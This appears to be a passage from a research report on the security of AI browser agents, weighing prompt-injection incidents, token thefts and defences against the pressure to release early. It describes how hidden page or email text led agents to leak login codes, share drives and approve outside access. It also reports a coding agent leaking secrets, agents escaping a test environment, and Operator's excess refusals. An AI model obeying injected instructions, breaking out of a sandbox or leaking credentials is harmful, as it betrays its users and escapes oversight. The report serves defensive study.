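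In August, Zenity demonstrated more extensive attacks. Notebookcheck reports that a single email led Claude in Chrome, when asked to summarise the inbox, to send out the user's Gmail and share their entire Google Drive. The attacker also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode that asks before acting. Zenity also demonstrated attacks on Atlas, including unauthorised Amazon purchases. Zenity had reported its findings in late 2025 and early 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the flaws as still unpatched. OpenAI closed Atlas a few days later, for the business reasons described earlier.

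Zenity's results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July test, in which no browser attack got past auto mode on its newest models. Some of the difference may come from the models, which were weaker when Zenity began its work. A demonstration also requires only one success, and researchers can keep adjusting an attack until it works.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection or a competing product. A University of Washington team has less commercial interest in the results, although Microsoft partly funded its research. The team studied seven AI browsers and found that four gave attackers ways around the rule that stops one site from reading another's data. It carried out the attack on Atlas and found the conditions for it in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini. Perplexity and OpenAI declined the team's report, and Anthropic didn't respond.

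| Demonstration | What the agent exposed | Vendor's response | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave on Comet, August 2025 | Email address and login code | Acknowledged within two days | 19 days, and then incomplete |
| LayerX on six products, June 2026 | Dummy login credentials | One fix, one failed patch, one report closed, three silences | No working fix for Anthropic's extension after five months |
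| Manifold on Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | Gmail, a document and its comments, calendar | Acknowledged, then closed as already tracked | None after 54 days |
| GhostWriter, July 2026 | The agent's memory | Not known | Not known |
| Agent data injection, July 2026 | Control of clicks and code | Not known | Not known |
| Zenity on ChatGPT Workspace Agents, July 2026 | Any connected work account | Patched | Within four days |
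| Zenity on Claude in Chrome and Atlas, August 2026 | Email, files, other accounts, purchases | Unpatched at publication | None after several months |

*Sell First, Fix Later* implies that developers who release early spend heavily on repairs, but the slow cases in the table are evidence against that. Manifold's case is the hardest to reconcile with it, because Manifold thought one line of code would stop the forged clicks. Anthropic may have judged the remaining risk small, since an attacker first had to get a malicious extension into the user's browser. But attacks that use malicious extensions keep appearing. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported a September demonstration of the same general kind against agents in five products, including Claude in Chrome.

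### Mistakes without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) described a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It searched all of the computer's environment variables, where programmers often keep secrets, and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Earlier warnings didn't help, because the agent didn't retain them between sessions. TechRadar tagged the story with the name of a NordLayer product, so the account may come from a company that sells a remedy.

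The most comparable cases come from tests. No attacker was involved when an OpenClaw agent typed its credentials into the pie shop's form, or when OpenAI's Astra disclosed data in its mock workplaces. In each case the agent had access to far more than its task required. Mistakes like these cost money even when nothing is stolen, because an owner should replace a password that an agent has copied into a log or a chat even if no outsider is known to have seen it.

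In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Adversa digest reports more than 17,000 logged actions. The agents were being evaluated and weren't working in a customer's account, so the incident is poor evidence about the risk of giving an agent access to an inbox.

### Stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesloft confirmed that an intruder used these tokens to copy customers' Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August 2025. Security Affairs' *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* quotes the company's notice.

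The intruder was mainly looking for more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, describes how the intruder searched the copied records for passwords and cloud computing keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google then discovered that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

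Salesloft traced the break-in to its own GitHub account, which the intruder used between March and June. The intruder later got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the tokens. When CyberScoop reported on Salesloft's findings in September, the company hadn't explained how this happened or why it stored the tokens there.

Estimates of how many organisations were affected differ. BeyondMachines reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. Google's count may include companies that lost nothing, and the count of 22 may omit companies that lost data but did not announce it.

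Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for programmers, suffered a similar theft in 2026. Vercel (2026) traces the attack to Context.ai, a small AI company whose tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into Vercel's systems, and read customers' environment variables. The attack exposed only variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, but these can include keys and passwords. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, later found a few more accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October, six months after announcing it.

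In a *Security Update*, Context.ai confirms its part. It had stopped an intrusion into its Amazon cloud account in March and told one customer. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite with a work account. Arcade, a software vendor, describes the suite as a consumer product that let people connect AI agents to their other applications.

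Neither company's account involves anyone tricking a model. The thieves presented stolen tokens directly to Salesforce and Google, which accepted them. They could have done the same with tokens from a calendar app with no AI, so both incidents could fairly be called ordinary breaches of software companies.

Agents still contributed to these losses. An agent is more useful the more accounts it can reach, so customers have a reason to issue tokens, which the vendor then stores. That makes a small AI vendor a much more attractive target than its size suggests. A single break-in at Drift gave attackers a way into hundreds of organisations, whereas a hostile web page works only if an agent reads it and follows its instructions. Developers have published a good deal about how well their models resist such instructions, but the documented losses depended on how well a vendor protected its stored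 tokens, which attack success rates don't measure.

### Do few known attacks mean low risk?

Criminals have seldom been caught hijacking an agent through prompt injection, which a developer could cite in defense of early release. In 2025 a director of security products at Google called such attacks "exceedingly rare". The Second Thoughts essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* repeats the remark and reports no known attacks outside controlled tests, except for hidden text in research papers asking AI reviewers for praise.

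The evidence from 2026 is thin and comes mostly from security vendors, who have a reason to exaggerate the danger, but much of it supports the developers. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* concedes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Adversa declared that attacks on agents had "stopped being a thought experiment" in July, but its digest for that month lists only two items as incidents: the Hugging Face break-in and a flaw that researchers found in an Amazon coding tool. Neither involved a criminal hijacking a customer's agent.

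Criminals have planted malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, although these were closer to conventional malware. The AI Agent Store (2026) summarises what it calls a live incident, reported by the security company Mitiga, in which a booby-trapped job-interview exercise led a coding agent to send out a programmer's Amazon cloud keys in under two minutes. The summary is too brief to show whether the programmer was a real victim. If so, this was the kind of attack researchers had been predicting.

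Many hijackings could also go unnoticed. A hijacked agent that forwards an email uses the right account and a valid login. aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes an attack in which the stolen data left from ChatGPT's own servers, so the user's computer held no sign of a breach. Companies with professional security staff were slow to notice much less subtle thefts. An intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account months before anyone raised the alarm, and Context.ai did not notice that tokens had been stolen even after it found the break-in.

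We can't tell from public reports how many agents criminals have hijacked without some idea of how many attacks go undetected. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals hijack 1,000 agents in a year, victims recognise one case in 50, and one in ten of those becomes public. The public would hear of two cases, the same number as if there had been only two hijackings and both victims had noticed and disclosed them.

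Reporting of known flaws is also patchy. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) does not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The Hacker News looked into Manifold's findings and found no advisory from Anthropic and no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Errors can also inflate the record. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, credits LayerX's test to both LayerX and the University of Washington, apparently merging two separate studies.

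Even if attacks have been as rare as they look in the first two years, that may be little evidence of how common they will become. The Second Thoughts essay compares agents with personal computers, which went on sale in the late 1970s and had no serious trouble with viruses for another 10 to 15 years. Attackers could make little money from a machine that few people owned. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, so on the same timetable serious attacks would begin between 2034 and 2039.

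The real delay should be shorter. Early computers mostly exchanged programs on floppy disks, but agents are online from the day of release, and criminals already have a market for stolen logins. Developers can also respond faster than Microsoft could in 1995. But engineers then already understood how to build a secure operating system, and agent developers have no comparable solution to move towards.

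Prompt injection may be rare because it is hard, in which case it should stay rare as agents spread, or because agents haven't yet been worth attacking. There is some evidence for the second explanation. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised its business clients to block AI browsers altogether, according to Snow in *AI web browsers are here. They're not safe*. Any clients that did so put some of the most valuable inboxes out of attackers' reach. In January 2026 Snow described the demonstrated attacks as fairly limited, involving things like email addresses, verification codes and browser settings, but by August Zenity had demonstrated attacks that shared a user's entire Google Drive and shopped on Amazon.

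## Can an agent be useful with less access?

A developer that releases an agent also decides which accounts it can reach, what it can read and when it must ask the user for permission. Tighter restrictions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but most of them also make the agent less useful. The attack on Comet is a good test of each design. A user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and a hidden comment made the agent take a login code from the user's inbox and post it as a reply.

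### Asking the user first

The mildest restriction keeps the agent's access intact but makes it stop before actions that are hard to undo. Before adding this restriction to Operator, OpenAI tested an unprotected version on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email tasks. The agent made 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

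In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, the finished version of OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI says these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator also refused 94% of artificial requests for banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions.

Those figures are about mistakes. Confirmations are less reliable in an attack because the model controls when they appear, and a hijacked model may skip them. OpenAI calls these measures "speed bumps" for attackers. In the Comet attack, a confirmation prompt would have appeared before the agent posted the code, and a user who wanted only a summary would have had good reason to refuse. Watch mode, which paused Operator on email sites if the user looked away, could have helped sooner, since the user would have seen their inbox open for no reason. But a user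 who has to watch the agent work saves little time by using it.

Confirmations also work only if people read them. After many harmless prompts, users can get into the habit of clicking "yes", which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers worked on a coding task and the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

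Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six, so adding a tired human behind the check would have helped very little. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. The company also had a commercial reason to drop the prompts, since it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

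The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may guard their own inboxes more carefully. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to think about some questions. An agent that asks once, before opening an inbox not mentioned in the task, may get a more careful answer than one that asks 50 times.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. He also doubts any version could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in running a project's tests. He now wants to find a productive way to run agents without giving them the data or tools that could cause harm.

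### Limiting the credential

A password manager that fills in logins for an agent would have made no difference in the Comet attack, because the user was already logged in to Gmail. 1Password began offering such a feature in early access on 8 October 2025, for agents that run on a service called Browserbase. Wang says the password travels over an encrypted channel from the user's device to the agent's remote browser. The user has to approve each use, so the agent can't log in while the user is asleep.

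Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what the agent can do after login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends creating a token for each task that records who asked for the work and why. The agent's software exchanges this token for credentials that work briefly, for one service and one action, and keeps those credentials out of the text the model reads. A token for "summarise this page" would not include permission to read email, so the Comet attack would fail when the agent tried to open the inbox. But if the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the token has to allow access to the inbox, and a hostile message can exploit that access.

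Short lifetimes also make stolen tokens less useful to a thief. The intruder who took Drift's tokens used them for ten days, which would have been impossible if the tokens had expired within an hour and the intruder couldn't renew them.

Permission to read needs its own limits, even if a person approves everything the agent sends. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. By the time a person approves a reply, the agent has already read the records and may have other ways to disclose them. Narrow permissions are most inconvenient for recurring jobs. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people value agents for chores such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. If permission ends with each task, someone has to renew it each day.

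Logged-out browsing limits access even further. In the Comet attack, a logged-out agent would have reached Gmail's login page instead of the inbox. A malicious page could still distort the agent's summary or get the agent to repeat something from the user's request. The agent could compare prices or collect reviews, but not answer email or reorder groceries from the user's account.

### Two abilities out of three

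Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this kind of restriction into a general rule. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- reading untrustworthy content
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Meta's wording also covers deletions and purchases.

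Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox's contents. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, so that it never sees the spam. The developer could also run the assistant in a test environment with no real email to steal, or let it read everything but require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. In the Comet attack, an agent with this last restriction might still have opened the inbox and read the code, but it couldn't have posted the code.

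Each of the three versions makes the agent less useful. An assistant that reads email only from close friends will miss the airline's notice of a cancelled flight. Meta allows an agent's abilities to change during a session. For example, an agent could research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private systems. Such an agent could plan a trip around the user's calendar but couldn't book it.

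The rule requires supervision, usually by a person, for a task that needs all three abilities, so approval fatigue becomes a problem again. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background jobs in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. An agent in a logged-in browser has all three abilities from the start.

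### Tracking where data came from

Some research from 2026 lets the agent keep all three abilities but controls what passes between them. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps sites from reading each other's data, is an older control of this kind. An agent gets around it because it still has what it read on one site in memory when it types on the next.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leaks private data. They used imitations of ten kinds of private site, including email and banking, and of five kinds of site where the data might leak, including Reddit and Google Forms. The agent did a harmless task on a private page, then another on a page where they had planted instructions to reveal what it had seen. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the instructions requested.

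The researchers ran each of the 50 pairings three times, and Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and in 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks were handwritten, and the researchers did not refine them against either browser.

Their defence, SOPGuard, labels each piece of text with the site it came from. When the agent writes something new, the model must identify which earlier texts it drew on, and the new text inherits their labels. If the agent then tries to type the text into a different site, the user sees a pop-up naming both sites and must approve or deny the transfer. In BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero. Tasks took 2–6% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. The leak rate is zero partly because Wang and colleagues count any transfer the user approves as authorised.

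In the Comet attack, the user would have seen a warning that text from Gmail was about to go to Reddit, which is much clearer than most permission prompts. But if a hostile email contained instructions to forward the code to another address, the agent would stay within Gmail and no warning would appear.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, try to close that gap with information-flow control, which tracks who could have influenced each piece of data and who may see it. Website operators mark which parts of their pages they vouch for and which parts other people wrote. They also mark private text and list the sites that may receive it. The user lists the operators they trust. The SPIDES system replaces untrusted and private text with a placeholder before the agent sees the page.

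On the Reddit page, the agent would see a placeholder instead of the malicious comment. It could pass the placeholder to a second model without tools, and the user would receive that model's summary. The second model might obey the comment, but the worst it could do is write a bad summary. The main agent can also request the comment itself. If it does, SPIDES from then on treats the agent as possibly influenced by an attacker and asks the user before the agent opens or clicks anything on a trusted site such as Gmail.

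Zverev and colleagues tested the system on 28 linked imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, they simulated the worst case by replacing the main model's next actions with the attacker's once the hostile text reached it. The attack rates below, averaged over five repetitions, therefore measure how well each design contains an agent that has already been compromised. They aren't comparable with the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

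| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks that succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
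| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |

SPIDES lowered the task completion rate of three of the models by 5 to 11 percentage points. The two Opus models completed no fewer tasks with it, and Opus 5.5 completed more. The provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks that involved credentials or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of those refusals by hiding the text. Running costs roughly doubled, from $0.17–0.66 per task to $0.37–1.42.

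SPIDES also asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that real users will do much worse, although it is easier to take two requests per task seriously than fifty.

The bigger obstacle is that websites must add the markings and keep them accurate. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already supply. If a site on the user's trusted list has no markings, SPIDES treats everything on it as trustworthy. If a user had trusted Reddit before it marked its comments, SPIDES would not have protected them from the Comet attack.

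### Checking at the website

A hijacked agent can also approve access for someone else, and that access may last long after the agent has finished its task. OAuth's consent screen protects an account by requiring the owner to click an approval button, but an agent in the owner's browser can click it too.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on a local test server. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the default positive option. The agent followed a link and approved an outside program's access to the account, although the code on the screen contained the word "privileged". In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish some setup tasks, and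 the page supplied an outside address that would receive the account's billing events from then on.

All 73 attacks succeeded when there was no defence. With a harmless note instead of the malicious one, the agent attempted neither action in any of 92 runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and seven of ten attacks still worked. With the same instruction, only one of ten attacks worked on another version of the pages, which labelled the note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have thought the instruction was a strong defence.

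Hossen proposes a check on the server that receives the request. Before the agent reads any page, the server gets a record of what the user's task authorises, and it rejects any approval that doesn't match. With this check in place, the agent still sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs, and the server rejected every one. The server accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had named the action. The test used fixed pages and simple tasks, so it shows little about how often the check would misread an ordinary request.

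A request such as "Finish the pending setup tasks" authorises nothing, so the user has to restate it with the exact address. The website also has to identify when an agent is acting and receive the user's task through a channel that web pages can't alter. Even then, a rejected attack can continue through the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the server stopped, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access.

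The check in Hossen's test wouldn't have caught the Comet attack, because nobody was granting access to an outside program. A similar check on Perplexity's login page could have blocked the sending of a code when the user had asked only for a summary.

### Which protections remove the feature?

Comet, Claude for Chrome and Atlas appeal to people because the agent can work in their logged-in accounts without much supervision. Some protections remove that ability, and others were not ready when the products launched.

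| Protection | Effect on a logged-in agent | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations, refusals and watch mode | Keep most of the feature but require attention | January 2025, in Operator |
| Narrow access tokens | Cost little for single tasks, more for recurring ones | 2012, in OAuth |
| Password filling without showing the model | Requires the user's approval at login | October 2025, in early access |
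| Logged-out browsing | Removes the feature | October 2025 at the latest, in Atlas |
| Rule of Two | Removes unattended use | 31 October 2025 |
| SOPGuard | Adds a question when data moves between sites | June 2026, as research |
| SPIDES | Loses up to 11 points of completed tasks and needs websites to cooperate | October 2026, as research |
| Hossen's server check | Requires specific requests and websites to cooperate | October 2026, as research |

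The ideas behind these research systems are older than the systems. Zverev and colleagues trace information-flow control to 1976, and they trace the idea of pairing a model that acts with one that only reads to a 2023 proposal by Willison. CaMeL, a 2025 system described by the Frontier Model Forum, turns the user's command into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from. These designs suit an agent with a few well-defined tools, such as one that sends email. They are harder to apply in a browser, where the same click tool can follow a link or delete an account, and a single page can mix the operator's text with a stranger's. Developers in 2025 therefore had the principles but no tested design for a general browser agent.

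Perplexity could have stopped the Comet attack by limiting what the agent could do when the user clicked the button to summarise a page. Summarising a page doesn't require access to an inbox or the ability to post, so switching these off wouldn't have made the summary any worse. Perplexity could also have copied Operator's confirmations, which were six months old when Comet launched, but Comet only began asking before purchases later. A request such as "deal with my email" is much harder to protect, because the agent has to read strangers' messages, use private information and send replies, and the user wants it to do all of that unattended.

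## Was competition the cause, and would later release have been safer?

Perplexity launched Comet without confirmation prompts, which OpenAI had shipped six months earlier. It may have been rushing to beat rivals, but a developer might also think the risk is small, trust its safeguards, want to learn from real users, or need revenue to satisfy investors. Any of these could lead to an early launch even without rivals.

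The developers' own statements help assess some of these explanations. OpenAI told users that Atlas's safeguards wouldn't stop every attack, so it can't have believed that they would. It may still have expected successful attacks to be rare. That judgement could have been sincere and even correct, given how few criminal hijackings have come to light. Anthropic gave a similar reason for releasing computer use in 2024, though it was judging the risk of a catastrophe, not of a stolen login. A wish to learn explains the small previews of Operator and Claude for Chrome better than it explains the release of Atlas, which every Mac user could download on the first day.

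Pressure from investors is harder to separate from pressure from rivals. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025 but made no profit, and had committed more than $1 trillion to the companies that supply its computing power. It would have needed new things to sell even if Google had never built a chatbot. But investors also care whether OpenAI keeps those users, so a rival's success worries them. A decision that changed because of something a rival did would be better evidence of competitive pressure.

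### Reports from inside OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its new models from months to days. The story cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, but some expected less than a week with a new model, o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said OpenAI made the cut to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

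This is fairly strong evidence, from eight sources, that competition shortened safety work at OpenAI, but it concerns a model, not an agent with a user's logins. The testers worried about people misusing o3, for example to develop biological weapons. Before launch, OpenAI reviewed o3 for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Those categories cover what a model could do or help someone do, but not how easily a stranger could turn it against its user.

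Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* also quotes a tester who gave a different reason for the hurry: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Strong demand would also tempt a company without rivals to hurry. OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the work, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few months earlier, OpenAI had reportedly delayed Operator because of prompt injection, so even if it rushed o3, it did not rush every release.

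In the "code red" of December 2025, competition delayed work on agents. On 1 December, six weeks after Atlas came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo calling for faster improvements to ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before. To free up people, Altman postponed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes the postponed work more broadly, as "autonomous AI agents". Bloomberg had its own source for the memo but took that detail from The Information, while the Associated Press relied on The Wall Street Journal.

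The memo is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's plans within weeks. It also fits the theory of business stealing, even though Altman postponed the new agents. A company defending its customers would move staff to the product they use. Google was threatening the chatbot, which had hundreds of millions of users, while ChatGPT agent had reportedly lost most of its users. But Altman didn't postpone the new agents to make them safer, and Atlas stayed available throughout.

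These accounts all depend on unnamed staff or leaked documents. Sworn testimony or a securities filing would be stronger evidence, because a company can face penalties for false statements in either.

### Apple's late Siri

Apple held back an assistant with deep access to personal data while its competitors released theirs. In June 2024 it showed a version of Siri that could find things in a user's messages and email and act on them in other apps, but in March 2025 it postponed those features. TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025) reproduces the statement in which Apple said the work would take "longer than we thought" but gave no reason.

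Two outsiders suggested reasons for Apple's delay of the new Siri, though both said they were guessing. Willison (2025) had "a hunch" that the delay was about security, because the new Siri would have access to private data, read messages from strangers, and be able to act. The technology journalist Lance Ulanoff suspected a conflict with Apple's privacy principles.

Apple's executives blamed quality. The Siri manager Walker told staff, in leaked remarks that Willison quotes from a Bloomberg report, that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, and that competitors "might have launched them in this state or worse". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave Ulanoff (2025) a fuller account that June in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. He said Apple had been working on two designs for Siri. It spent months improving the simpler one,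 then concluded that it would never be good enough and switched to the other.

A year later Mike Rockwell, who had taken over the Siri team, said they had rebuilt Siri from scratch, as the title of TechRadar's *We tore it to the ground* (2026) suggests. That doesn't quite match Federighi, who had told Ulanoff that the second design extended the first rather than starting over. But all three executives gave quality as the reason, and none mentioned security in the remarks reporters quoted.

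Apple released the result, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, eighteen months after announcing the delay. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos and act in apps. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, points out that it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Apple's engineers had acknowledged the problem in June in *Secure your app*, a talk for iPhone app developers. They called prompt injection "an active research area" and advised developers to reduce the risk, since nobody could remove it. They described a system that considers how dangerous an action is and what is happening on the phone at the time, and asks the user before a high-risk action. They also recommended hiding sensitive data from the model and blocking risky actions while the phone is locked. They said they had used some of the talk's defences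 when designing Siri AI.

So even if Willison's hunch was right, Apple didn't wait for a solution. Its delay is better evidence that competition doesn't always force a launch. Apple was under "growing pressure to catch up with rivals", according to eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026), and still took another year and a half. It could probably delay without losing many customers, because few people replace their phone over a late assistant. Competition may have affected when Apple announced the features more than when it released them. Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple showed them in 2024 partly because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its plans for AI.

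Apple's reason for waiting also fits Akerlof's argument about what buyers can see, because the delay was over a defect its customers would have noticed. A Siri that failed one request in four would embarrass Apple in front of every customer, but one that a stranger could hijack would seem to work normally until somebody tried.

None of these reports shows that a developer launched an agent earlier because of a rival. They show that competition affected how OpenAI assigned its staff and, according to the Financial Times, how long it tested a model. Competition therefore probably influenced the agent launches of 2025 too, but this evidence doesn't make it likely that those launches would have come much later without competition.

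### The case for releasing gradually

A launch hurried by competition could still be the right decision if early release makes agents safer. The argument is that real use reveals attacks that testing misses, developers quickly fix the weaknesses, and little harm occurs meanwhile because few people have the agent. OpenAI reasoned this way about Operator. It expected attackers to invent new prompt injections after the launch, so it planned to monitor a small group of users, improve the safeguards, and then gradually admit more people.

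OpenAI repaired Operator's monitor in one day, raising the share of test attacks it caught from 79% to 99%. The new attacks came from a session in which testers tried to break Operator, not from customers. The episode shows that OpenAI could repair a monitor quickly once it knew what to look for, which supports more testing before release at least as much as it supports releasing early. One person told the Financial Times that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, which also supports more testing before release.

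Other repairs took longer. Perplexity issued its first fix for Comet within two days, but the flaw didn't appear to be closed until 19 days after Brave reported it, and the repair was still incomplete. Anthropic's extension still had the forged-click flaw after 54 days.

How much this matters depends on how many people have the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers hijack one user in 1,000 each week, victims notice and report one hijacking in 50, and a repair takes 19 days. On average, 50 people will be hijacked by the time someone reports it, whether the agent has a thousand users or a million. With 1,000 users, the first report takes almost a year, and about three more people are hijacked during the repair. With a million users, the first report arrives in about eight hours, but about 2,700 more people are hijacked during the repair. If the developer could fix the flaw in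 a day, that number would fall to about 140.

A small preview therefore limits the damage but reveals attacks slowly. In practice it would reveal them even more slowly than in the example, because criminals have little reason to study an agent that only 1,000 people use. A developer would learn much more about real criminals from a wide launch, but only after enough people had connected their accounts to make the crime worthwhile. The main weakness of the argument is that the small number of users that keeps early harm low also limits what the developer can learn about attackers.

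Researchers can find attacks without waiting for criminals. Brave discovered its attack on Comet soon after the browser went on sale. That supports early release to the extent that Brave needed a product to examine, but Brave didn't need thousands of customers to have connected their inboxes. Perplexity could have given outside researchers the browser and some test accounts first, as OpenAI did with Operator.

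A developer can also release an AI system widely before giving it much power to act. Researchers at RSAC tested the model that Apple runs on its devices and, Fox News reports, manipulated it in 76 of 100 attempts. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4. Apple thus learned of a weakness from a released product before it launched the new Siri, which has access to messages and apps, in iOS 27.

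Ordinary users can teach a developer other things, such as which tasks people want and where the agent makes mistakes. They are also good at noticing excessive caution. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator quick to refuse. On the company's standard test for needless refusals, Operator avoided them 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Users can report a needless refusal, as Brundage did when Operator stopped over a meme, but not a theft they haven't noticed. A developer that relies on feedback from a preview may therefore hear many more reasons to loosen its safeguards than to tighten them.

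### Objections to early release

Some people who bear the risk never agreed to it. Operator's first users paid for a product labelled a research preview, and many presumably wanted to experiment, but the people whose messages were in their accounts had no say. Consent is also weaker for a free product like Comet, since someone who downloads a browser may not know that researchers have already hijacked it.

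Users also can't undo every loss. They can change a stolen password, but they can't make a thief give up a copied letter about someone's health. Fixing the flaw quickly protects that kind of data only for people the attacker hasn't reached yet.

Access that a developer grants early may be hard to withdraw. Second Thoughts gives the example of Windows 95, in which almost any program could change any file. Programmers had come to depend on this, so restricting it would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft eventually had to move its customers to a different operating system, Windows NT, which took until the 2000s. Agent developers have more control than Microsoft had, because they can change many permissions from their own servers. But users build habits around an agent, and companies build it into other features. According to *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski,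 2026), iOS 27 users who have turned on the new Siri also invoke it when they pull down the screen to search for an app. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it gave users an app with more access.

A developer could answer all these objections by pointing out that cautious release may send users to a riskier rival. That answer works only if the developer's own agent is safer. OpenAI could have said it about Operator when Comet appeared, but Perplexity could hardly have said it about Comet. OpenClaw also weakens the argument, because it spread while Atlas and Claude for Chrome were already available, among people who wanted an agent with almost unlimited access and chose it over these safer ones.

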